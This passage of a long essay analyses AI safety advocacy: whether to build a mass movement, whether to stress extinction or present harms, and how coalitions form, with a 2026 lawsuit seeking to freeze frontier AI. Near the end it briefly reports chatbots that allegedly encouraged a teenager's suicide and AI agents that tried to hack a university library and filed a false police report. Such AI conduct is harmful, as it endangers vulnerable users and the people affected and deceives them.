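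Leicht made his case against this in September 2025, two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. When the campaigner John Sherman accused him of wanting to keep the public out, Leicht replied that he objected to organisers and funders manufacturing public involvement, not to people getting involved. He added that if concern is as widespread as Sherman believes, nobody needs to build a movement for it.

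Much of the dispute is about facts. The two sides disagree about whether public pressure produces laws that reduce the risk, whether a coalition of people with different worries would stay together, which messages get people to act, and whether radicals discredit moderates.

Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a movement has to stick to its demands, while good AI policy has to keep changing. A pause at the level of GPT-4 would be unworkable now, as would strict rules for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, once a popular threshold. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits without losing supporters, because everyone could see whether deaths were falling. There is no such count for the risk of extinction, and some apparent victories might increase that risk. Campaigners may celebrate if a company stops releasing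 its strongest models and uses them only internally, but a thief could still steal the models or the company could lose control of them, with fewer outsiders watching.

PauseAI agrees that a movement cannot rally behind a carefully hedged list of policies, so it asks only for a pause. It describes the pause as a means to an end and says it would back a better one if it appeared. Its members might not follow, since they joined for the pause. Elmore argues that advocates need only supply the intent of a law, because legislators will rewrite the wording anyway. Leicht thinks this gives politicians too much room, because they could satisfy a vague demand for regulation with rules that do little for safety.

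His example is Brexit. The Leave campaign united people with very different motives behind a single demand, and he argues that nobody could then transfer their support to another cause. One of his readers disagreed, pointing out that the same leader had since reassembled much of that coalition around migration and the claim that elites had thwarted Brexit. That suggests a movement can survive a change of demand, but not that the new demand will be better policy. The San Francisco marches also changed their demand between March and July without losing turnout, but two hundred committed people are easier to redirect than two million.

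### Who would join, and what would they want?

Leicht doubts that arguments about loss of control alone can attract enough people to form a mass movement. Organisers would have to draw on fears about jobs, the environment, inequality and the power of technology companies. These causes have simpler demands and more supporters, so he expects them to take over the movement. jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* describes people who regard AI as something billionaires are forcing on an unwilling public, and who don't much care whether ChatGPT is useful. They could join a march against the AI companies in large numbers without sharing safety researchers' goals.

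Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who has worked on AI safety since 2021, told Transformer he feared that passionate people with "a really bad and possibly counterproductive understanding of the situation" would overwhelm an alliance, and gave data centres' water use as an example. Andy Masley, who writes to correct what he considers exaggerated claims about AI's environmental impact, is also very worried about advanced AI, and people ask him why he does not go along with the exaggerations for the sake of safety. He sees the backlash as a chance to get more people thinking about AI, but doubts it will do much for safety by itself.

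A founding director of PauseAI's Australian branch estimates that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances. The branch still tries to keep its message to politicians focused on extinction. PauseAI requires its national groups to adopt a common mission and code of conduct, and can withdraw their right to use its name. These rules may protect PauseAI from a takeover, but they give it no control over what a much larger public asks for outside PauseAI.

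Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab thinks technical experts underestimate how well the public can understand a complicated subject, and told Transformer that some are "very rude and dismissive" about public involvement. She takes the climate movement as her model because its campaigners made a global problem tangible by connecting it to local ones such as traffic pollution. Climate groups could use many methods because they shared a goal, and she suggests that AI groups meet regularly to look for a shared goal too.

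Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First responds more bluntly to the fear that others will take over the movement. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), he calls Leicht's position a kind of "anti-politics". He argues that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that the groups that have organised will shape the result. If safety advocates stay away, he says, their concerns will be left out even if nobody takes over their movement.

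PauseAI US admits anyone who supports its proposed solutions, whatever their reasons. By August 2026 Leicht had a more precise objection to this. He told ChinaTalk that workers who fear for their jobs mainly want AI kept out of workplaces. A government could grant that while companies kept building stronger systems for internal use. This could satisfy the workers but give people worried about extinction almost nothing. The argument seems better than his general warning about capture because it identifies the offer that could split the coalition.

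### Which messages would bring people in?

Sherman, a former television producer who now campaigns on AI risk, worries mostly about extinction but wants to reach people through "side roads" such as their children's safety or a data centre near the local school. McCoy also expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. Leicht sees this approach as a sign that the movement is already drifting away from safety.

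PauseAI puts more weight on who delivers the message, and concludes that local groups and friendships will do more for mobilisation than advertising. It draws on a 1986 study by the sociologist Doug McAdam, who compared people who took part in Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 voter registration drive in Mississippi, with people who applied and then withdrew. Nearly all of them believed in the cause, but those who went were more likely to know other participants and to have organised before. PauseAI's conclusion fits these findings, although McAdam studied applicants who already shared the cause's goal.

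### Experts, funders and radicals

In 2025, 99 United States senators voted to remove a proposal that would have stopped states from regulating AI. Leicht thinks they did so because they believed the public opposition was genuine. In his view, politicians treat a few thousand active campaigners as evidence of wider public opinion. If they learn that safety donors recruited those campaigners, they will stop trusting that evidence, and may dismiss people who would have objected without being recruited.

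He also worries about guilt by association. Most people know little about AI safety, so they could easily judge the whole field by its most visible protesters. Research on climate protest suggests that a radical group can help moderate groups when people see them as clearly distinct (a positive radical flank effect), but AI groups often share donors and staff. Elmore replies that the public already tells radicals from moderates in animal welfare, where moderates still get meetings even though radicals break into farms.

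Some events of the past two years support Leicht's view. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted with him just over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old over the firebomb attack on Sam Altman's house, and reporters found that he had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. Transformer instead interprets the attack as a foreseeable result of frightening people without giving them anything political to do. It adds that decades of warnings about climate catastrophe have produced little violence against oil executives.

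Leicht's alternative is a collection of narrow organisations, each representing people with a particular stake. He admires Encode, a youth group that has made progress on laws against AI-generated images of child abuse. Artists could campaign on copyright and workers on employment. If one of these groups embarrassed itself, safety researchers' reputations would not suffer. But none of the groups would have much reason to campaign against superintelligence, so the plan still leaves existential risk to experts and officials.

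### Party politics

Supporters of a movement worry about polarisation almost as much as its opponents do. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US worked on environmental policy before AI and watched American climate politics split by party. He wants to avoid the same split over AI "at all costs". In 2023 Elmore imagined Donald Trump announcing that he wanted to pause AI. She thought the phrase "pause AI" would become useless overnight and people who disliked Trump would start to favour faster development. She expected AI to become a party issue whether or not safety advocates campaigned in public, and hoped a diverse coalition would limit the damage. *The current AI strategic landscape*, by a veteran of campaigns on inequality and emissions, also supports a broad movement and calls a left-right split almost inevitable.

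As of the autumn of 2026, large majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents wanted tougher rules on AI, and neither party had made the issue its own, Winsor (2026) reported in *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’*. Within days, though, Democrats were loudly demanding regulation in response to Coxon's resignation, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* Climate change also had support in both American parties before it divided them, so the present agreement may not last.

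### How long would it take?

Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against slavery. The trade was deeply embedded in the economy and ending it was extremely costly, he told Transformer, "and yet they did it anyway". The abolitionists also combined pressure on Parliament with a popular campaign, much as Miller would like AI groups to do.

Miller is right that the abolitionists changed minds quickly. Campaigners formed their national committee in 1787, and five years later more than 500 petitions against the slave trade reached the House of Commons. But Parliament did not ban the trade until 1807, and slavery itself lasted about another three decades. Many people in AI safety expect superintelligence within a few years. If they are right, a movement that progressed at the same pace might win public support in time, but not legislation.

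PauseAI expects to move faster, partly because people threatened by AI would be protecting themselves, while most British abolitionists were campaigning for others. Fournes is more than 80% confident that, with ten times the funding, PauseAI could build a large and effective movement in under two years. PauseAI has not received that funding, so the prediction is untested.

### Predictions and changes of mind

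In August 2026 Leicht said he would not be surprised if AI played a fairly quiet part in November's midterm elections, because politicians did not yet know what voters wanted. But *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, 40 went against the industry. Leicht also predicted that politicians would study the election results and feel obliged to act in the next Congress, which has yet to meet.

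The results weaken part of Leicht's original case. He had warned safety advocates against releasing a chaotic political force, but it emerged mostly without their help. Staying out of public campaigning will not keep AI out of populist politics, so McCoy's question of who influences the result has become more urgent. But Leicht had also said that public support for regulation would probably come without a movement to build it, and he was right. The exit poll also doesn't show that voters share the safety movement's main fear of extinction, since people can vote against a data centre for other reasons.

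Only some of what Social Change Lab hoped for has happened. A widely shared grievance emerged and two trigger events occurred within eighteen months of its list, but marches about existential risk still draw only hundreds of people.

Leicht has softened his position without abandoning it. In March 2026 he still called a pause "bad policy and worse politics". That spring he admitted to Transformer that there was a huge gap in understanding between insiders and everyone else, and that he had no solution. By August he thought a coordinated slowdown could be good if companies moved some computing power from training new models to running existing ones. He also thought a fairly broad populist base would support slower development. But he still thought no government would impose an indefinite pause, because he expected it to crash the stock market. He also doubted that safety needed mass support,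 because senior American officials were already frightened enough by cyberattacks to listen to experts.

Others have moved further towards public advocacy. BlueDot Impact's *AI safety needs more public-facing advocacy* reached the conclusion in its title after interviews with about 30 people in the field, mostly in Britain. Yudkowsky and Soares, who did more than almost anyone to shape the idea of existential risk from AI, treated persuading the general public as a distraction for much of their careers. They have now written a book for general readers, and Soares has toured to promote it.

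## What to tell the public: extinction, present harms, or both

Advocates who address the public have to choose what to warn it about. Some want to say plainly that AI could kill everyone. Others would start with harms people can already see, or explain how those harms are connected to extinction. Many critics of the AI industry want campaigners to stop talking about extinction.

### Saying that extinction is the concern

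Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wants other people who work on AI risk to speak as bluntly as he does. He made his case in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, an essay he wrote in 2025 shortly before his book with Yudkowsky came out. He argues that listeners notice a speaker's embarrassment, so people who mention extinction apologetically teach others to treat it as a fringe worry. He thinks a speaker will do better by presenting it as an obvious, serious threat that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies also take seriously.

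He describes a dinner at which he encouraged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really feared. The boldest suggested that a future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official was much more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, and thought this could start within three years.

Soares also cites the response to advance copies of the book. He and Yudkowsky asked roughly seven national security professionals to endorse it, and five praised it strongly. But most of the elected officials and AI workers they asked declined to comment, and members of Congress who praised the book in private would not do so in public. The endorsements show that some influential people will accept the argument when it is made in a whole book, but a voter spends only a few seconds on a leaflet.

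Soares also thinks that demands should match the danger. He had advised the drafters of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for tougher rules. After the veto, one of the drafters, a friend of his, concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial, but Soares thought it had been too timid. He argues that people who really believed everyone might die would not ask for annual reports, so the request looked "fishy" and politicians took the bill for an attempt at regulatory capture in an ordinary new industry.

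He admits that the veto fits either explanation. ControlAI's results in Westminster are evidence against his view on this point, because more than 100 politicians signed a statement that combines a warning of extinction with a mild request.

Another reason for PauseAI to keep mentioning extinction is that its recruits might otherwise feel tricked. Many join for other reasons, as its Australian branch has found. At the mock trial of Google DeepMind in 2025, protesters cited extinction in their placards, speeches and comic sketch as a reason to care whether the company had kept its word. Transformer reported that PauseAI's leaders also spoke about existential risk at the London march in February 2026, but one marcher complained afterwards that a PauseAI speech had left it out.

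One PauseAI organiser used to favour recruiting people on any grounds. He expected them to start worrying about extinction later, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come round to the moral case. He persuaded the organisers of a Facebook group for artists opposed to generative AI, with about 80,000 members, to share PauseAI's material, and nobody responded. Media campaigns about copyright did little better. He now thinks that extinction should be prominent in everything PauseAI does. But his experience doesn't show that the artists would have responded to a warning about extinction. They may have noticed that a pause on training new models would not stop existing ones from imitating their work.

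### Starting with harms people can see

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, give the opposite advice. They take existential risk seriously, but doubt that warnings about it can mobilise the public. Existential risk came last in their own test of messages, and they offer three psychological explanations for people's resistance to it. They would instead recruit people through worries about jobs and children, and expect the resulting political pressure to produce rules that reduce the larger risks too. The two lead authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI.

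One is that people avoid thinking about death. The paper relies on terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s. According to this theory, reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* attracts attention, but that most people then dismiss the message.

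This is the weakest of their borrowed findings. A 2010 review of 277 experiments found a moderate effect. But in *Many Labs 4* (2022), Klein and colleagues had 21 laboratories repeat a classic experiment with about 2,200 people and found no effect. Supporters of the theory dispute that analysis. Even if they are right, the theory predicts that frightened people will hold more tightly to their existing beliefs, and most people already want stricter rules for AI.

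Research on public health campaigns is probably a better guide. Tannenbaum and colleagues, in *Appealing to Fear* (2015), combined studies of more than 27,000 people and found that frightening messages generally changed attitudes and behaviour. The messages worked better when they also told people what they could do. But many of them concerned dangers that a person can avoid alone, for example by seeing a doctor, which isn't true of extinction.

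The paper's second explanation is that people underestimate how fast something grows if it keeps doubling, so forecasts of AI rapidly improving itself sound unrealistic to them. This error is well established, with psychologists reporting it since 1975, even in highly educated people. It may also be correctable. When Lammers, Crusius and Gast corrected it in experiments on the coronavirus in 2020, people became more supportive of social distancing. It is less clear how much the error matters here, since people can fear a machine cleverer than any human without calculating a growth rate. The error would also make people underestimate how soon AI could take their jobs, which is one of the subjects the paper recommends.

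Finally, Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people engage less with information that has no connection to their own lives. They cite the self-reference effect, a reliable finding that people remember words better after considering whether the words describe them. This finding concerns memory, so it is weak evidence about whether people would sign a petition. Their general point is still plausible, because any parent can imagine losing a child, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

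*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is an awkward case for this argument. The paper credits the film with changing public opinion, although no viewer had lived through a nuclear war. The paper's answer is that viewers knew about Hiroshima, and that many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. But the film also followed ordinary people in Kansas, so a good story may supply some of the personal connection that an abstract warning lacks.

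The paper recommends stories of individual deaths partly because people judge a danger to be more common when they can easily recall an example. Searches for "AI regulation" had been close to zero for years, then rose in late August 2025 when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues consider such stories useful "regardless of how common they may be". Soares could object that this approach is hardly candid, because it relies on the audience overestimating the danger.

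Their survey of five countries also gives only limited support for avoiding talk of extinction. It found that 57% of people worried about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships, but the paper cites other polls in which around 60% worried about losing control of AI. So if present harms have an advantage, it must be that people are more willing to act on them.

### Connecting the two

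Social Change Lab argues in Waging Nonviolence that campaigners should not have to choose between talking about extinction and talking about present harms. It calls on them to link the Hollywood writers' strike to protests by technology workers, and wrongful arrests to insiders' warnings about existential risk.

Frieda Lurken of Pull the Plug also sees no need to choose. She told Transformer that people could discuss present harms alongside "less likely but very serious scenarios". Soares would not call extinction less likely, so a campaign that mentions both kinds of harm can include him and Lurken only if it doesn't say how likely extinction is.

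Neither Lurken nor the article explains how a wrongful arrest is connected to human extinction. Campaigners could say that both have the same cause, that small failures foreshadow large ones, or that the same laws would help with both.

The common cause people usually propose is that companies are racing to release products with too little oversight. At the February march, Rachael Kent, a lecturer who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. People can accept this link without an opinion about superintelligence, so it probably excludes the fewest people. But someone who blames corporate power may want to break up the largest companies, which could leave more developers racing each other. A government laboratory could also lose control of a dangerous system without any company involved.

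A campaigner who presents small failures as warnings of larger ones has to show that the same weakness causes both. This is fairly easy with a chatbot that encourages a child to harm himself or an agent that breaks into another company's computers, since in both cases the developers tried to prevent such behaviour and failed. It is much harder with a wrongful arrest that happened because police trusted a bad match from a facial recognition program, since that is little evidence of whether a future AI would escape human control.

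Listeners can also draw the opposite conclusion from this argument. If developers fix the chatbot, people may expect them to fix later systems too. Past warnings that didn't come true strengthen that expectation. In NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*, the AI researcher Sara Hooker recalls that Sam Altman thought GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, was too dangerous to release, a worry that now seems quaint.

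Laws that would help with both kinds of harm include independent testing before release, compulsory incident reporting, and liability, which makes companies pay for the damage they cause. Their supporters do not have to agree about which harm matters more. But some measures help with only one. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of removing biased and abusive text from training data, which might reduce present harms but do nothing about existential risk. Even a testing law can miss one kind of harm, because a test of whether a chatbot is safe for children will not reveal whether it can deceive its developers.

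### Dropping extinction

Timnit Gebru, who objected to the pause letter in 2023, thinks that talk of extinction helps the companies it is supposed to restrain. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she argues that their leaders market faulty, unreliable products as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent". She says they then lobby to regulate themselves, which helps them avoid liability under existing laws. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026), the journalist Gil Duran interviews her and asks whether the apocalyptic story is a marketing scheme for taking natural resources and power. The technology critic Paris Marx makes a similar case in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*.

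Gebru and others also propose the distraction hypothesis, that talk of existential risk draws concern away from present harms. The linguist Emily Bender says in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) that companies' warnings draw attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, also criticise Bernie Sanders, who wants to restrain the industry, for hosting a panel on AI's existential threat.

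Some critics are less sweeping. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that AI poses many real risks, but argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that the constant focus on the end of the world has made matters worse. Hooker worries about who would control a slowdown. She suspects that the largest companies would set the pace for everyone else, and asks why leaders who say they are afraid don't act on that fear in their own companies.

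*Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, by Belshaw, quotes a moral argument from Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute. AI systems already harm low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people. She says that waiting to act until AI also threatens the most privileged person in the world implies that harm to everyone else did not matter. Her argument could hold even if extinction were likely and nobody were distracted from present harms. Campaigners on existential risk can reply that a catastrophe would kill those people too, but that doesn't settle how much of their effort today's victims deserve.

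Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction hypothesis as an argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk attracts hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not yet exist. The second premise is that these effects draw attention and resources away from present harms.

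They find little support for any of this. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success explains both the money and the warnings more simply. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated debates about their own products, usually by playing down the dangers. Whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from telling regulators about safety risks, which would be strange if the company wanted to steer discussion towards future risks by making people afraid. They concede that some distraction from present harms is possible, but California's governor signed laws on deepfakes in the same year that he vetoed SB 1047.

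One of its authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, and most of its evidence predates 2025. Critics had better evidence by September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's resignation dominated the news. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect, Philip Ball complains that journalists treated people in the industry as the natural experts and ignored those who questioned the industry's account. But the warnings did not stop American voters from acting on a present harm two months later, when they voted against the industry in local ballots on data centres.

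Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is sceptical of many claims about AI, has said publicly that he was wrong to think warnings about extinction distract from AI's present harms. He distinguishes between distracting individuals and distracting the coalitions that influence policy, and no longer believes that either happens. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi count against the first. On the second, he points to Biden's executive order, which benefited both safety and ethics campaigners even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

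The claim that extinction talk serves the industry is harder to dismiss. Leading AI companies fought SB 1047, which would be odd if they had warned of catastrophe to get regulation, but is consistent with Gebru's claim that they want to regulate themselves. A company can also profit from a true warning, so we can't tell from its motives whether the danger is real.

### The same death told in four ways

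Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

A campaigner who agreed with Soares would mention the case briefly, as evidence that developers cannot reliably control even today's systems. They would then turn to superintelligence, where a similar failure could kill everyone. They would end by asking for an international ban on building superintelligence, which would not change the chatbot that Raine used.

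If the campaigner followed Trippenbach and colleagues' advice, she would focus on the boy and his family. She would describe a lonely teenager and a chatbot that was always available, and parents in the audience would think of their own children. The obvious demands would be age limits, alerts to parents, and a rule that a chatbot must direct a suicidal user to human help. OpenAI could meet all of these demands and still train stronger models as fast as before.

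An advocate who wanted to link the two dangers could begin with the same family, then explain that OpenAI had released a product whose behaviour it could not fully predict and was building far more powerful ones. This argument supports requiring independent testing before release and reporting of serious incidents. To address both dangers, the tests would have to cover dangerous abilities as well as conversations with children.

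Gebru would leave out the future and object to any suggestion that the chatbot had decided to do harm. In a WIRED interview about models that had supposedly gone rogue, quoted in Moskovitz (2026), she said that when a bridge collapses, people ask who built it so badly, not whether it was ethical or why it chose to fall. Told this way, Raine's death is a case of a defective product, and the remedy is a lawsuit under existing law, which his parents chose.

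Campaigners who link the two dangers could support that lawsuit too, since a company that has to pay for a death has a reason to test its next model more carefully. Soares would have less use for it, because nobody would be left to sue after an extinction.

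## Can groups with different reasons work for one goal?

A parent may want AI companies to test their models because a chatbot harmed a child, while a safety researcher may want the same tests because a future model could escape human control. Both can write to a senator about the same bill without first persuading each other. A single movement on AI would depend on many agreements of this kind. Legal scholars were studying such agreements long before AI campaigners needed them.

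### Agreement without a shared theory

Judges on the same court often disagree about what rights are or how to read a constitution, but they still have to decide cases. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) explained that they do this by agreeing on the result and a narrow reason for it, and leaving out their deeper principles. If they disagree about something abstract, they look for something more specific they can agree on. For example, three judges could rule that the police needed a warrant to search a phone, although one cares about privacy, another about property and the third about following earlier cases. In his lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein suggested that much democratic debate works the same way.

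People can also agree on an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, treats this as a second kind of agreement and gives freedom of speech as an example. It helps people write constitutions because they can all accept the wording and leave the hard cases to later courts. A campaign has no court to settle its hard cases, so agreement on wording alone may never produce a policy.

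Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea to AI policy, where some researchers worried about AI's near-term effects and others about its long-term ones. They proposed that the two groups work together on particular policies when the practical problem was urgent and their theoretical dispute looked unlikely to end soon. One of their examples is disinformation made with AI, which some people might want to stop to protect the next election, and others because a badly informed society would cope worse with far more powerful systems. Another is military AI, on which the Future of Life Institute had already worked for years alongside groups with more immediate concerns.

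Stix and Maas support their proposal with two historical cases. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s kept to concrete policy goals, and their work helped lead to the 1972 treaty that limited such systems. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in 2003, and Stix and Maas think the field missed a chance to interest politicians in developing the technology responsibly. Both cases involved small communities of experts, though, and a public movement is much harder to hold together.

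Stix and Maas also acknowledge three weaknesses in such agreements. An agreement may be brittle, because groups that have never examined their underlying dispute can't tell which new question will end the agreement. It is also a stopgap, and groups that settle on one policy early may cut short a discussion that would have led them all to a better one. Finally, a careless agreement may contain only vague principles, for example that developers should act responsibly. Stix and Maas call this "a worst-of-both-worlds scenario", since the groups stop discussing their differences and still get no policy.

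To avoid that, groups need a shared demand, meaning a concrete measure they all support for different reasons. American campaigners have tried to create one several times since 2025.

### Defending state laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years by adding a clause to a large budget bill. Republican governors objected because they wanted to keep their powers. Child-safety groups, musicians, unions, consumer organisations and AI safety groups all had state laws they wanted to keep or pass. These opponents could all work against the clause without agreeing on what the states should do next.

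At the end of June, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz offered a compromise that could have divided these opponents. It shortened the ban from ten years to five and exempted laws protecting children, artists and workers. A children's charity or a musicians' union could have accepted its exemption and stopped opposing the ban. But the exemptions did not cover laws that put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, so no group could be sure that the laws it cared about were safe. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen replied in *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium 'Revision'* (2025) that "this new language fixes nothing." Blackburn abandoned the compromise, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

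Senators agreed less than the margin suggests. Once the compromise had collapsed, they gained nothing by voting with the losing side, and even Cruz voted for removal. Supporters of a ban on state AI laws were soon trying again. By December 2025, state lawmakers from both parties were condemning the new effort, according to Public Citizen's *Bipartisan Group of State Lawmakers Condemn Federal AI Preemption Efforts* (2025). Robert Weissman, the group's co-president, later said that a proposal from President Trump would mean almost no AI regulation in the United States, according to MLex's *'Disgraceful' Trump AI policy proposal would preempt state laws, Public Citizen says*.

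The coalition has survived these attempts. More than 130 groups, including the service workers' union SEIU and the environmental group Center for Biological Diversity, signed a letter against another bill, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, according to Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*. Each new version threatened the same state laws, so the groups didn't have to renegotiate. The coalition would find it harder to stay together against a bill that paired the ban with strong federal rules on superintelligence. Some safety groups might accept that trade, while groups defending state laws on deepfakes would lose the laws they had fought for.

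### A declaration signed by left and right

The Future of Life Institute sought a broader agreement in January 2026, when it gathered about 90 people in a New Orleans hotel. None knew beforehand who else was coming. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) describes church leaders and conservative academics sitting next to trade unionists. The institute deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, had noticed that companies' interests came to dominate any meeting they attended.

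The institute published the resulting Pro-Human AI Declaration in March. Its signatories include Steve Bannon, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Progressive Democrats of America, PauseAI and ControlAI. Meredith Whittaker also signed, despite her criticism of the focus on future threats.

Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists 33 principles, although Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) counts 34. Some are close to being policies. For example, companies would have to test chatbots before release for whether they increase suicidal thoughts, and executives could face criminal penalties for catastrophic harm. Nobody could develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. Other principles,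 such as the one that AI must not curtail liberty, could be read in many ways. The Future of Life Institute asked signatories to agree only with "the spirit" of the text, and one of them, the Project Liberty Institute, added a note that the provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration".

No principle mentions biased or discriminatory decisions, on which much of the ethics camp built its reputation, or the land, power and water that data centres use. Joe Allen of Humans First told Nguyen that the participants had quickly agreed that AI should not have sole control of lethal weapons, but the only weapons mentioned in the published text are weapons of mass destruction. A principle on discrimination might have driven away some of the institute's conservative signatories. Without one, civil-rights groups had less reason to join, and neither the AI Now Institute nor Color Of Change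 was on the list of organisations in May.

At least 94% of attendees approved of every position, but the Future of Life Institute had chosen whom to invite. The institute also paid for a survey of 1,004 likely voters, 69% of whom wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. According to its *New Poll* (2026), interviewers presented people with pairs of opposing statements. That is a reasonable way to learn which side people prefer, but it doesn't show whether they would base their vote on the issue.

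Randi Weingarten, the president of the teachers' union, took part for a practical reason. She told Nguyen that her union alone could put only limited pressure on legislators about children's safety, and that they would be more nervous if other unions, religious organisations and some people from the other party joined in. The results so far are modest. The institute began a multimillion-dollar publicity campaign and agreed to work with Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement of Shared Principles on AI*. These measures deal with present harms and do nothing to prevent superintelligence.

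### A halt to building data centres

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez made a more definite demand on 25 March 2026, when they introduced a bill to ban the construction of data centres "until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation". Sanders said that AI would affect the economy, democracy, privacy, emotional well-being and "our very survival as human beings". Almost any campaigner could find a reason in that list to support the bill. People who object to a data centre near their home would get a halt to building, and people who fear superintelligence would get slower growth in computing power, at least in the United States. Understanding AI reported that organisers of the San Francisco march that month celebrated having "Bernie on our side".

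These supporters would also have to agree on which laws should end the ban. A safety group might be willing to let construction resume once testing of new models is compulsory, but that would not help residents who don't want a data centre nearby.

Sanders's allies and safety advocates have also competed for seats in Congress. In a North Carolina primary in March, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam, while a super PAC led by the safety advocate Brad Carson supported Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won. In San Francisco, Scott Wiener, who wrote the vetoed safety bill SB 1047, ran against Ocasio-Cortez's former chief of staff, Saikat Chakrabarti. Voters choose candidates for many reasons besides AI, so groups that agree on a bill may still work against each other in elections.

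By mid-November Congress had still not regulated AI, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News. The Democrats had just won control of the next Congress, which may improve the chances of an AI law.

### A lawsuit to freeze development

On 12 November, four non-profits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Three of them, Public Citizen, the child-safety group Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, had signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. The fourth was the Irreplaceable Education Fund. Athrappully (2026) reports that they want an immediate injunction to stop each company from developing or releasing any system more capable than its best current model.

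The plaintiffs gave different reasons for suing in a joint statement, published in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*. Phil Aroneanu of the Irreplaceable Education Fund talked about jobs, children's schooling and household electricity bills. Brooke Istook, who runs Heat Initiative, said that chatbots had pushed children towards suicide. She added that the protections her group had fought for would not be enough if companies lost control of stronger systems. Weissman objected to executives taking risks at the public's expense, and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI stressed that companies were handing AI research over to AI.

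Like Sunstein's judges, the plaintiffs share a narrow legal reason. They argue that the companies are breaking California's Unfair Competition Law by creating a public nuisance and endangering other people's computer systems. But they also agreed on much more than they needed to. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they describe executives' warnings that AI could kill everyone and add that "Defendants are not wrong". A consumer group and a children's group have therefore endorsed in court the kind of warnings that Timnit Gebru regards as marketing.

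Recent incidents may have made it easier for these groups to work together. The complaint opens with the break-in at Hugging Face, then describes AI agents that tried to hack a university's digital library and gave a false report to the Philadelphia police. Both camps could use these incidents as evidence, because they had already happened to real organisations and the agents were acting without human control.

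The groups that care most about present harms have compromised the most, because a freeze would leave today's chatbots running, including those that Istook blames for harming children, and would let employers go on replacing staff with existing systems. The plaintiffs could also disagree about when to end the freeze. Aroneanu wants it to last until the technology is under control and Americans have "a say and a stake in its future", but someone concerned only about extinction might be satisfied once the technology is under control.

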